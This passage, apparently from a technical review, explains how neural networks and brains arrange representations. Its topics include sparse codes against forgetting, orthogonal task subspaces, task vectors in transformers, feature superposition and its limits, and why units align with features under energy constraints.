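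Removing the step that silences most units made the code dense. Final accuracy averaged 0.07 for two versions with dense codes, barely above the 0.05 expected from guessing, and 0.64 for two with sparse codes. Accuracy also depended on the learning rule. The fly-inspired version, in which each example strengthens only the connections from active units to the correct class, reached 0.75. A standard classifier on the same sparse code, which also weakens connections to wrong classes, reached 0.54. If two similar images belong to different classes, training on the later one weakens the earlier class's connections from the units they share.

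Shen and colleagues fed the algorithm features from a network already trained on other images and fixed the expansion layer in advance. Their experiment therefore tests how well a network keeps associations, and leaves out the harder problem of learning new features without forgetting old ones.

Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) built a model based on the two-system theory in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*. The slow learner is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code (here 48 numbers) and rebuilds the image from it. The fast learner is a modern Hopfield network, which stores codes and returns one when given a cue. The model learned handwritten digits two at a time, and the Hopfield network stored the codes of 5% of the images from the first pair, about 600. While the model learned later pairs, random cues made the Hopfield network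 return old codes, which the autoencoder turned back into images and trained on alongside the new ones.

A separate classifier correctly identified 89.7% of the images that the finished model rebuilt, compared with 67.8% without the memory network and 95.6% for an autoencoder trained on all ten digits together. An equal mix of old and new images worked best.

Jun and colleagues found that images of the same digit lay further apart in the memory network than in the autoencoder, and interpreted this as pattern separation. But distance also grows with the length of the patterns, so it does not measure overlap. They did not vary how separate the stored codes were, so the improvement may come from replay alone. The autoencoder was better at restoring images with a blacked-out centre, so they assigned pattern completion to the neocortex, whereas the theories of Marr and Rolls assign it to CA3 in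 the hippocampus.

### Two tasks in one network

A network can also separate tasks while keeping overlap within each one. Flesch and colleagues taught 32 people to accept or reject pictures of trees. The correct choice depended on branch density in one context and leaf density in the other, which people had to learn from rewards and penalties.

The researchers trained small ReLU networks on a simplified version and varied the size of the starting weights. Large weights produced "lazy" learning, in which the hidden layer stayed close to its random starting point and most of the useful learning happened in the readout, much as in Marr–Albus theory. Small weights produced "rich" learning, in which the hidden layer reorganised itself around the tasks. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks tolerated noisy inputs better. Rich networks also kept their full accuracy with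 three of their six main components, while lazy networks needed eight of nine.

Rich networks separated the tasks by using context to switch units on and off. Suppose the two features of a tree are a and b, both between −1 and 1. One hidden unit receives a, plus 1 in the first context and minus 1 in the second. Another receives b with the opposite context signals. After the ReLU, the pattern is (a + 1, 0) in the first context and (0, b + 1) in the second. Patterns from different tasks are orthogonal, so updating the readout weights on one task doesn't change the output on the other. Two trees with the same a give identical patterns in the first context, whatever their b, so what the network learns about one applies fully to the other.

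Up to about 60% of the units in the rich networks responded in only one task. Silencing these units reduced accuracy to about 70%, the level a network would reach by using one rule for both tasks. Silencing the other units had no effect.

In people, fMRI patterns in parts of frontal and parietal cortex best matched this orthogonal arrangement, while early visual cortex mainly followed branch density in both contexts. The irrelevant feature affected choices less in people with more orthogonal patterns, although the correlations were modest (0.27 to 0.38). In recordings from two monkeys doing a similar task with colour and motion, one animal's neurons fitted the orthogonal arrangement, while the other's mostly represented a single feature. Flesch and colleagues later corrected figures in which they had switched the labels for colour and motion.

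Alternating between tasks is not always best for people. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reanalyses an experiment with the same kind of trees, in which people who practised one task at a time later did better on a mixed test than people who practised the tasks mixed. The paper's model reproduces this result with a slowly changing context signal and a learning rule that links each context to its own units. Practising one task at a time may help people notice that there are two tasks to separate.

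### When tasks are similar but not the same

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, varied the similarity of two successive tasks. People learned where six imaginary plants grew on a ring in summer and in winter. A fixed rule linked the seasons, such as winter always being 120° clockwise from summer. They then did the same for six new plants, with the same rule, a rule shifted by 30° or a rule shifted by 180°. Finally, the researchers retested them on the first six plants, without feedback on the winter locations. Linear networks with one hidden layer followed the same schedule.

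Each plant had its own input unit, so inputs never overlapped, and any transfer or interference had to arise in the hidden layer. The 180° shift reverses the rule but is harmless, because the correct answers under the two rules lie in orthogonal planes. Each answer can be written as four numbers, two for a summer position s and two for a winter position w. Under the original rule, w is s rotated by a fixed angle, and the answers (s, w) lie in a plane. Under the reversed rule, the answers have the form (s′, −w′), where w′ is s′ rotated by the same angle. The dot product of the two kinds of answer is s·s′ − w·w′, which is zero because rotating two vectors by the same angle preserves their dot product. A 30° shift tilts the plane by only 15°.

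After the 30° shift, the networks reused the same hidden subspace, learned the new rule quickly and then applied it to the old plants. After the 180° shift, they learned more slowly at first, built a second subspace at 90° to the old one, and kept the old rule. Interference was therefore worst when the tasks were similar enough to share a subspace but different enough to need different answers. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports a similar pattern in people's brains and in networks, with interference when the dimensions of two tasks were close but not identical.

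Among the 305 people, those with the 30° shift also transferred more and misapplied the new rule more often than those with the 180° shift. But they split into two groups. Just under half, the "lumpers", used the new rule at the retest, while the "splitters" returned to the old one. Rich and lazy networks showed a similar division:

| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
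| Drop in accuracy on meeting the new plants | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant with no winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations (memorised) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Splitters remembered individual plants better, so lumpers were not simply better or more attentive. Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity, so the claim that splitters hold the two tasks in more separate subspaces remains a prediction. The networks were linear, but the main effects also held in ReLU versions.

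When the hidden layer learns too, the gradients of the two tasks replace the patterns in the interference formula. A small step on one task changes the loss on the other by −η times the dot product of the gradients. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the cosine between such gradients in networks whose units each send only excitatory or only inhibitory signals. The cosine was high for two tasks that required the same response to a stimulus and near zero for two that required opposite responses. An ordinary network had similar cosines for both pairs and forgot earlier tasks faster.

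### Keeping shared variables parallel

A network that separates two tasks completely cannot use what they have in common. Suppose an animal meets good and bad objects in two contexts. One code uses (1, 0) for good and (−1, 0) for bad in the first context, and (1, 1) and (−1, 1) in the second. The direction from bad to good is the same in both, so a readout with weights (1, 0), learned in the first context, also works in the second. Another code is the same in the first context but uses (0, 1) for good and (0, −1) for bad in the second. There, the same readout gives both objects a score of zero.

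Neuroscientists call the parallel arrangement an abstract geometry. They test for it by training a classifier in one condition and measuring its accuracy in another, where chance is 0.5. No thresholded readout of the parallel code can select "good in the first context or bad in the second", for the same reason that none could select black circles and white triangles from a compositional code. A readout of the orthogonal code can, with weights (1, −1). Adding a third unit that is slightly active only for those two cases would let the parallel code support this selection and still generalise, so generalisation and flexibility are compatible.

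Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, started from a tangled, high-dimensional code and trained networks on many classification tasks that depended on the same few variables. The networks developed an abstract geometry, which let them learn new tasks from few examples. In Flesch and colleagues' study, by contrast, a parallel code for "accept" and "reject" fitted both the rich networks and the brain data worse than the orthogonal one. Those networks had only two tasks, and each depended on a feature that was irrelevant to the other, so the tasks had less to share.

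Learning can also make a code more abstract in animals. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares how strongly each neuron distinguished two contexts when one pair of colours signalled them and when another pair did. Across neurons, the correlation between these two measurements rose from −0.15 early in learning to 0.37 at the end, and a classifier trained on one colour pair then worked on the other. An abstract from the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) reports abstract codes for several variables at once in monkey prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus.

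The shared direction can also be reversed. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers used hippocampal activity to train a classifier to tell whether a person was on the left or right in a chasing game. When tested on the position of the prey, it scored 0.73 for the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 for the prey the person ignored. Swapping its two answers would raise the second score to 0.68, so the code for the ignored prey's position was related to the code for the person's own position but pointed the opposite way.

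### Two ways of inferring a task in transformers

A language model often has to infer its task from the prompt, and it can do so by recognising a task from training or by learning a new one from the examples. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that small transformers use nearly orthogonal subspaces for these two processes.

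In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict the next roll of a biased die, with each training sequence generated by a single die. They defined a task vector for each die as the model's average hidden state for that die, minus the average over all dice. Suppose three equally common dice roll a six with probability 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. After two sixes, the probabilities that each die produced the rolls are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The hidden state is then approximately the sum of the task vectors weighted by these probabilities, plus a part for the latest roll. When the researchers replaced the weights with random ones, the model's predictions shifted towards those for the matching mixture of dice.

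An unfamiliar die may not match any such mixture. To test how models handle one, the researchers drew 90% of the training sequences from three common dice and the rest from a varying number of rare dice. When there were few rare dice, the model treated a new die as a blend of familiar ones. When there were many, it relied on the frequencies of the rolls it had just seen, and its hidden states for new dice moved out of the task vectors' subspace. The switch depended mainly on the amount of data per rare die, and widening the model only delayed it.

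Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence here. The three task vectors sum to zero, so they span only a plane, and a random direction in the model's 128 dimensions has on average 2/128, or 1.6%, of its squared length in that plane. But the overlap started high and fell during training. The researchers also removed each subspace in turn, in this experiment and two others. Removing the task vectors' subspace eliminated most or all of the benefit of context for common tasks, and at most 13% of it for new ones. Removing a second subspace, found by optimisation, eliminated 85% to nearly 100% of the benefit for new tasks and at most 4% for common ones. Removing random directions had little effect.

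Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained language models on tasks such as translating English words into French. Familiar tasks moved the hidden states towards the matching task vector, while altered versions of the tasks left them nearly orthogonal to the task subspace, except in Gemma-3-4B. They did not intervene on these models. The task-vector description also failed for small transformers trained on sequences with hidden nested brackets. Their hidden states tracked the whole string of brackets so far, which no fixed task vector could summarise.

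Yan and colleagues prove that a model cannot predict sufficiently varied new tasks well while staying close to the task subspace, but their proof does not require the second subspace to be orthogonal to the first. They also intervened only after training, so it is unknown whether the separation protects familiar tasks from interference during training.

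## Storing more features than there are dimensions

Features, like inputs, interfere with each other when they overlap. A readout for one feature also picks up every other active feature, in proportion to the dot product of their directions. Orthogonal directions avoid this, but a layer with d dimensions can hold at most d of them, and language models seem to need more. Their vocabularies alone often contain more than fifty thousand tokens, while their residual streams typically have a few thousand dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of how a network could exceed this limit by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal.

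### How many directions fit

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. For vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the dot product averages zero and typically has a size of about 1/√d, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. The chance that it exceeds a tolerance ε, positive or negative, is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). A set of N directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so a random set has some chance of keeping every pair within the tolerance as long as N is no larger than

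N = exp(dε²/4)

For a fixed tolerance, this number grows exponentially with d, but slowly at first. In 1,000 dimensions, it is about 6 billion for a tolerance of 0.3, about 22,000 for 0.2, and only 12 for 0.1, which is fewer than the 1,000 exactly orthogonal directions that fit in the same space. In 10,000 dimensions, it is about 72 billion for a tolerance of 0.1.

Careful arrangement cannot remove the overlap once N exceeds d. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give the argument. The table of all N² dot products has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to N, so their squares add up to at least N²/d. That total equals the sum of all the squared dot products, and N of it comes from each direction's product with itself. The remaining pairs therefore have an average squared dot product of at least

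(N − d) / (d(N − 1))

When N is much larger than d, this is close to 1/d, the value for random directions. So a very large random set of directions is, on average, about as good as any other set of that size.

### The noise in a readout

An activity pattern made from packed features is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. A readout along one direction returns that feature's value plus a small contribution from every other active feature. In 1,000 dimensions, a feature with a value of 1 contributes about 0.03, with a random sign. The contributions partly cancel, so for k other active features the typical total is

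noise = √(k/d)

With 20 other features active, the noise is about 0.14, and with 200 it is about 0.45.

Suppose a feature counts as on when its value exceeds 0.5. With 20 features active, this threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above zero, and about one inactive feature in 5,000 exceeds it by chance. If the layer stores 100,000 features, that makes about 20 false alarms, as many as the active features. With 200 active, 13% of the inactive features exceed the threshold, or about 13,000.

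Widening the layer to 1,500 dimensions reduces the expected number of false alarms below one when 20 features are active. Storing ten times as many features at the same error level requires only about 1,850 dimensions, but having ten times as many active at once requires 15,000. Packing therefore works only if few features are active at once, while the total number of features matters much less.

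These are typical cases, but for an unlucky combination, all 20 contributions have the same sign and add up to about 0.6. A readout that must work for every combination of k features needs overlaps of order 1/k. Since overlaps are about 1/√d, the width d has to grow roughly as k². Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that linear readouts cannot do much better. For m features and a fixed error, a width proportional to k² log m is enough, and a width proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. Giving each readout a threshold hardly changes the requirement. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with the pattern needs a width of only about k log(m/k), but a single layer cannot easily carry out such a search.

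Their analysis also shows that feature directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal to one another, as long as each readout is nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between them is 0.8. The readouts (1, −4/3) for "cat" and (0, 5/3) for "happy" recover both values exactly. But these readouts have a length of 5/3, so they amplify noise in the pattern by that factor.

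### The toy model

The calculations so far show that packing is possible, but not that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n made-up features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

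h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back. The loss weights the squared error for each feature by its importance I:

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features in orthogonal directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are dense, but it can store more than m features when they are sparse. In one experiment, the network had two hidden units for five features of unequal importance. With dense features, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

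The smallest case shows why the ReLU matters. Let one hidden unit store two features with weights 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the readouts are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into the correct output, (1, 0). The output is also correct if only x₂ is active. If both features equal 1, h is zero and the network loses both.

Shi and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. If each feature is 1 with probability p, independently, the packed code has an expected squared error of 2p². Keeping one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an error of p, so packing is better when p is below 1/2. If the network outputs the dropped feature's average instead of zero, the threshold falls to 1/3. Without a nonlinearity, the best readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

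For a single active feature with a value of 1, the loss has two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first part is the error from representing features badly, and the second is interference. Negative dot products add no error when b is zero, because the ReLU removes them. Three directions at 120° to one another have pairwise dot products of −0.5, so two hidden units can store three features and perfectly recover any one that is active alone. But if all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

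In a pentagon of unit-length directions, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours, which the ReLU lets through. A negative bias can cancel this interference. With b = −0.45 and directions whose squared length is 1.45, a feature with a value of 1 is read back as 1 and its neighbours as 0. But these settings distort weaker features, so a value of 0.5 is read back as 0.28.

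Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature receives by dividing its squared length by the total squared overlap of all features, itself included, with its direction. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, these values clustered at a few fractions as sparsity changed:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
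| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Larger layers divided into mutually orthogonal blocks, each holding one such shape, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its block. The best arrangement also changed abruptly when one feature in a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others. The other four features then fit best as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the layer no longer represented the rare one.

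The researchers suspected that these shapes were partly peculiar to their model, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic activation tends to form one large block instead. The more general result is that gradient descent stores more features than there are dimensions when the features are sparse enough and a nonlinearity can filter out the interference.

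### Packing and scaling laws

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that packing helps explain this. They gave the features in the toy model different frequencies and used weight decay to control the amount of packing. Under strong decay the network represented only the most common features, but when a rule pushed every feature direction towards length 1, it represented nearly all of them.

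With little packing, the loss came from the features the network dropped, so it depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1) in a layer of width m. For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. With strong packing, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies, so doubling the width halved it. This matches the geometry, since the squared overlap between feature directions is about 1/m. The loss fell faster only when the frequencies were very uneven, with α above 1.5.

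Liu and colleagues tested this on real models by treating each token as a feature and its output-layer weights as that feature's direction. In four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on width fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

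The overlap measurement is weak evidence for a learned arrangement, because random directions would also give 1/m. The loss is more informative, but other mechanisms can also produce an exponent near 1, and wider models usually have more layers. The fit also includes a constant for each combination of model family and test text, because language is partly unpredictable. A language model has to assign a direction to every token in its vocabulary, so packing in the output layer is hard to avoid. The result does not show how many features the intermediate layers represent.

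A model can improve either by packing in more features or by reducing the interference among them. In the toy model, stronger packing gave lower loss at the same width. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments by Kong and colleagues in which less interference improved performance at a fixed number of parameters.

### Computing with packed features

Later layers also have to compute with the features they receive. Suppose a network must detect every pair of features that are active together. With one unit per pair, m features would require about m²/2 units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a method for sparse inputs that needs only about m^(2/3) units, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each unit receives a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. To detect features A and B together, a readout averages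 the units whose subsets contain both. If A and B are both active, all these units respond. Otherwise only a few do, because their subsets happen to contain some other active pair. For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100, compared with 499,500 pairs.

Even so, computing features takes many more units than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of problems, a network with n units can compute at most about n²/log n features, although storing N features can take as few as about log N units. Such a network has roughly n² weights, which have to specify which features to compute. The limit applies to networks that must be able to perform any task in a large family, so it doesn't rule out the scheme for pairs, which produces about n³ outputs from n units but always computes the same thing.

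In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide the stored pattern must be when each pair of features has its own readout with a threshold. The readout sums to about 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the pair's features are active, so the natural threshold is 1.5. Far more pairs have one active feature than two, so a threshold above 1.5 needs less width because it guards better against false alarms.

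The required width also depends on how success is defined. Errors cluster, because one feature that reads too high by chance can cause errors in many of the pairs it belongs to. Keeping the average number of errors near zero therefore takes more dimensions than making most inputs error-free. For 20 active features out of 100,000, the leading-order formulas give about 4,600 dimensions for the first requirement with a threshold of 1.5, and about 2,900 for the second with the best threshold. Reading the features one at a time took about 1,500.

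Trained networks don't necessarily use these constructions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that small networks trained on the pairs task developed dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the theory.

Packing also makes the weights harder to interpret. If one feature drives another in the next layer, the weights that connect them also connect other features that overlap with either. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these unintended connections a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits across all inputs. For a single input, most of the unintended connections don't matter because the features they connect are inactive. A description that covers all inputs has to separate them from the useful ones.

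### Do real language models pack features?

Polysemantic units, which respond to several features, first suggested that networks store more features than they have dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to several. But a rotation can make every unit respond to several features even when the layer has a dimension for each one. Shi and colleagues also describe work in which a unit responded to several features because of its random starting weights, and still did after training, although the layer had enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

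Stronger evidence would be a single decoder that recovers more features than there are dimensions, all to a stated accuracy. Researchers can check this in the toy model because they chose the features. In a language model they first have to find the features, usually by training a dictionary, a large set of directions from which a few can be combined to rebuild each activity pattern. Such dictionaries often contain many more directions than the layer has dimensions, but their designers choose the size in advance, so it doesn't show how many features the network represents.

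A feature can be readable even if the network doesn't use it, as with "red" in the local code for coloured shapes. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to change it and observe the effect on the output. The case for packing inside real models therefore rests mainly on plausibility. Language involves a great many concepts, any one text involves few of them, and small networks pack features under those conditions.

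### Features that are not independent directions

The noise estimate √(k/d) assumes that interference has random signs, but real features occur in related groups. In the toy model, features that always occurred together took orthogonal directions if there was room and neighbouring directions otherwise. When there was room for only one of a pair, the network stored a mixture of the two. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

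*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that overlap between correlated features can be useful rather than just noise. Suppose most texts about beaches also mention summer, and the directions for the two features have a cosine of 0.5. A "beach" activation of 1 then raises the readout for "summer" by 0.5, usually moving it towards the right answer. Networks trained on realistic correlations, including those in internet text, used this effect. Their features formed clusters of related concepts and circular arrangements like those found in language models, particularly with few dimensions and with weight decay.

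Some properties correspond to a curve or to several dimensions rather than to a single direction. For example, a network might place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. If we count the days as seven features, they are heavily packed, with 2/7 of a dimension each, but if we count them as one circular feature that occupies two dimensions, they are not packed. Shi and colleagues cite evidence of both curved and multidimensional features in language models, but nobody knows how common they are.

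Even when features are ordinary directions, their arrangement can carry information. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of five features, "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails", stored in three dimensions. If the first three form a triangle in a plane and the other two point in opposite directions along the remaining axis, the geometry shows that they belong to two different games, a grouping that a list of five separate directions would leave out.

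Every bird and every fish is an animal, so the "animal" feature is active whenever "bird" or "fish" is. If the directions for "animal", "bird" and "fish" are a, b and f, then a bird produces the pattern a + b and a fish produces a + f. Describing these patterns with a, b and f takes two active features per input, while describing them with the combined directions a + b and a + f takes only one. The sparser description fits the data equally well, but it has no feature for "animal".

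**Counting the features.** Whether a layer stores more features than it has dimensions depends on what counts as a feature. The eight units of the compositional code for coloured shapes represent eight features, or 24 if combinations such as a green square also count, and a readout can detect each of them with a suitable threshold. The code therefore stores more features than dimensions only if combinations count. Elhage and colleagues recognised this difficulty and preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

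Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a network has a definite list of features. They assume that every activity pattern is a sum of at most K features from a list of M, that the features have sufficiently distinct directions, and that every combination of K features occurs with enough variety. Under these assumptions, they prove that any exact description needs at least K active features for some inputs, and that one using a list of fewer than M features needs at least 2K for some inputs. A strict hierarchy violates the assumption about combinations because, for example, "bird" never occurs without "animal". A further theorem covers hierarchies and predicts that large enough dictionaries contain both general and specific features.

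To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The two largest sizes were best at recovering every level of all three hierarchies tested, which included geography and biological species.

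These results make it less likely that dictionaries merely divide the data arbitrarily, but they do not establish the number of features. About 30% of the directions in the smaller dictionaries had no match in at least one larger dictionary size, and the theory treats M as unknown and probably very large.

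## When features line up with single units

Nothing about overlap, dimension or the accuracy of a linear readout determines what single units respond to. Suppose someone applies the same rotation Q to every activity pattern x in a layer and to every readout's weights w. Rotations preserve dot products, so

(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x

and no output changes. The lengths of the patterns, the cosines between them and the participation ratio also stay the same. (Pearson correlation can change, because it subtracts each pattern's mean across units, and that mean depends on the axes.) A layer can therefore keep its inputs well separated and its features exactly orthogonal whether or not any unit has a meaning of its own.

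Two units are enough to show this. Let two features with values a and b have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which are orthogonal. The activities are

unit 1 = 0.8a − 0.6b

unit 2 = 0.6a + 0.8b

Readouts that use the two feature directions as weights recover a and b exactly. If an experimenter silences unit 1, the readouts become 0.36a + 0.48b and 0.48a + 0.64b, so each one mixes both features. Testing the units one at a time would therefore suggest that the network has mixed the two features together. Removing the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead erases a and leaves b intact. Rotating the activations and readout weights clockwise by about 37° would give each feature its own unit, and the readouts would work exactly as before.

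### What singles out the units' axes

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) starts with a two-layer network that has no activation functions. If the layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the network computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, since (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁, so the hidden units' axes are arbitrary.

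An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes most of the freedom to rotate a layer without changing what the network computes. A ReLU turns the totals (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the totals are first rotated by 45°, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The only linear changes that can be undone after a ReLU without altering the result are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number.

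Such a layer has a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues contrast it with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input, where no coordinate is more special than any other direction. Researchers have to search embeddings for meaningful directions, for example by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". Elhage and colleagues warn that features often fail to line up even with a privileged basis, and activity can also avoid the privileged directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measures whether a trained network's activity patterns cluster around these directions or away from them.

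### When the cheapest code gives each source its own unit

Firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy. These constraints can favour one feature per unit. Suppose a and b vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Unit 1 in the example would fall to −1.4 when a is −1 and b is 1, so it needs a constant baseline of 1.4 to stay non-negative. Unit 2 needs the same baseline. If each unit carried only one feature, a baseline of 1 would be enough.

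Energy here means the average summed squared activity, which equals the total variance plus the squared baselines. Rotation leaves the total variance at 2/3. The aligned code therefore costs 2/3 + 2, or 2.67, and the mixed code costs 2/3 + 3.92, or 4.59. In general, a unit with weights m₁ and m₂ on two independent sources costs

(σ² + r²)(m₁² + m₂²) + 2r²|m₁||m₂|

where σ² is the variance of each source and r its largest value. The last term is the price of mixing, and it disappears only if one of the weights is zero.

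Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved a formal version of this in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. Their theorem assumes that the sources are independent, with the same variance and the same symmetric range. It also assumes that activity is non-negative and a linear function of the sources plus a baseline, and that its total variance is fixed, so that the code cannot save energy by reducing all activity to zero. In every code that minimizes energy use under these conditions, each unit responds to at most one source, though several units may share a source. A second theorem extends this result to a layer that must reconstruct a mixture of the sources, provided that the sources enter the mixture along orthogonal directions of equal length and the readout weights have a fixed total size.

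In simulations, small linear networks learned to map one mixture of six random variables to another. The hidden units specialised when activity was non-negative and both activity and weights were penalised, but stayed mixed if any one of these three constraints was removed. In a deep ReLU network given cubed inputs, the early layers were mixed and only the later ones specialised, probably because the early layers had to undo the cubing.

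A sparsity penalty did not have this effect. With the two uniform sources above and signed units, the summed absolute activity averages 1 for the aligned code and 0.94 for a code rotated by 45°, so an L1 penalty slightly favors mixing. It favors the aligned code if the sources are usually zero and rarely active together.

The published version of the second theorem omitted the requirement that activity be linear in the sources. A later correction by Whittington and colleagues shows that the theorem fails without it. As a counterexample, let u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, and let four units carry the positive and negative parts of u and v. Every unit responds to both sources, but none needs a baseline, because half of the units are inactive at any moment. The energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with readout weights of the same size.

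The energy penalty is also 2/3 when four units carry the positive and negative parts of a and b themselves, and for any other rotation. So this kind of penalty no longer favours alignment once units can split a source into positive and negative parts. The units in the ReLU simulations did specialise, but the theorems do not explain why.

### Why the range of joint values matters

The argument needs a weaker condition than independence. A mixed unit needs a large baseline only if its sources can reach their unfavourable extremes together, even if they rarely do. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact condition for linear codes that reconstruct their sources perfectly.

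Suppose a and b each still range from −1 to 1, but |a| + |b| never exceeds 1.2. On a plot of a against b, this cuts the corners off the square. The mixtures u and v now never fall below −0.85, where before they could reach −1.41. Mixing does not change the total variance, so only the squared baselines matter:

| Joint values of a and b | One source per unit | Units carry u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square, independent | 2 | 4 |
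| Corners missing | 2 | 1.44 |
| Only ±1, equal 95% of the time | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, the sources have a correlation of 0.9, but all four corners of their joint range occur, so the penalty for mixing them remains high. In the middle row, the sources are uncorrelated, and the penalty is lower.

The full condition compares every possible mixture, not just u and v. With each source centred on its mean, and its sign chosen so that it reaches at least as far above zero as below, the cheapest code has one source per unit if and only if

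(min Σ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes sources. The middle sum runs over pairs of different sources, counted in both orders, and the angle brackets denote an average over the data. For the correlated pair in the table, the weights (1, −1) give 4 − 1.8, or 2.2, on the left and 2 on the right, so the units stay separate by a small margin. Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differed in a single point, and removing that point was enough to make the best code mixed.

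They then looked for the same pattern in nonlinear networks. One network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred, the hidden units specialised in one answer or the other. Removing corner combinations, such as the lowest region number with the lowest position number, led units to mix the two answers. Removing the diagonal combinations did not, although it also made the two answers depend on each other.

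The theory also offers an explanation for two conflicting experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced places. In one, rewards stayed in fixed places all day, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards them. In the other, animals alternated between fixed rewards and randomly scattered ones, and the patterns rotated but still represented only place. Reward and place were correlated in both experiments, so independence cannot explain the difference, but only the second allowed every combination of the two. Recurrent networks trained on a similar task kept separate units for place and reward until every simulated room had fixed rewards. Both experiments predate the theory, so it did not predict their results.

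Requiring perfect reconstruction gives great weight to rare events. When Dorrell and colleagues let the code give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very unlikely combinations. In practice, a corner probably has to occur often enough to be worth representing.

### Mixed selectivity

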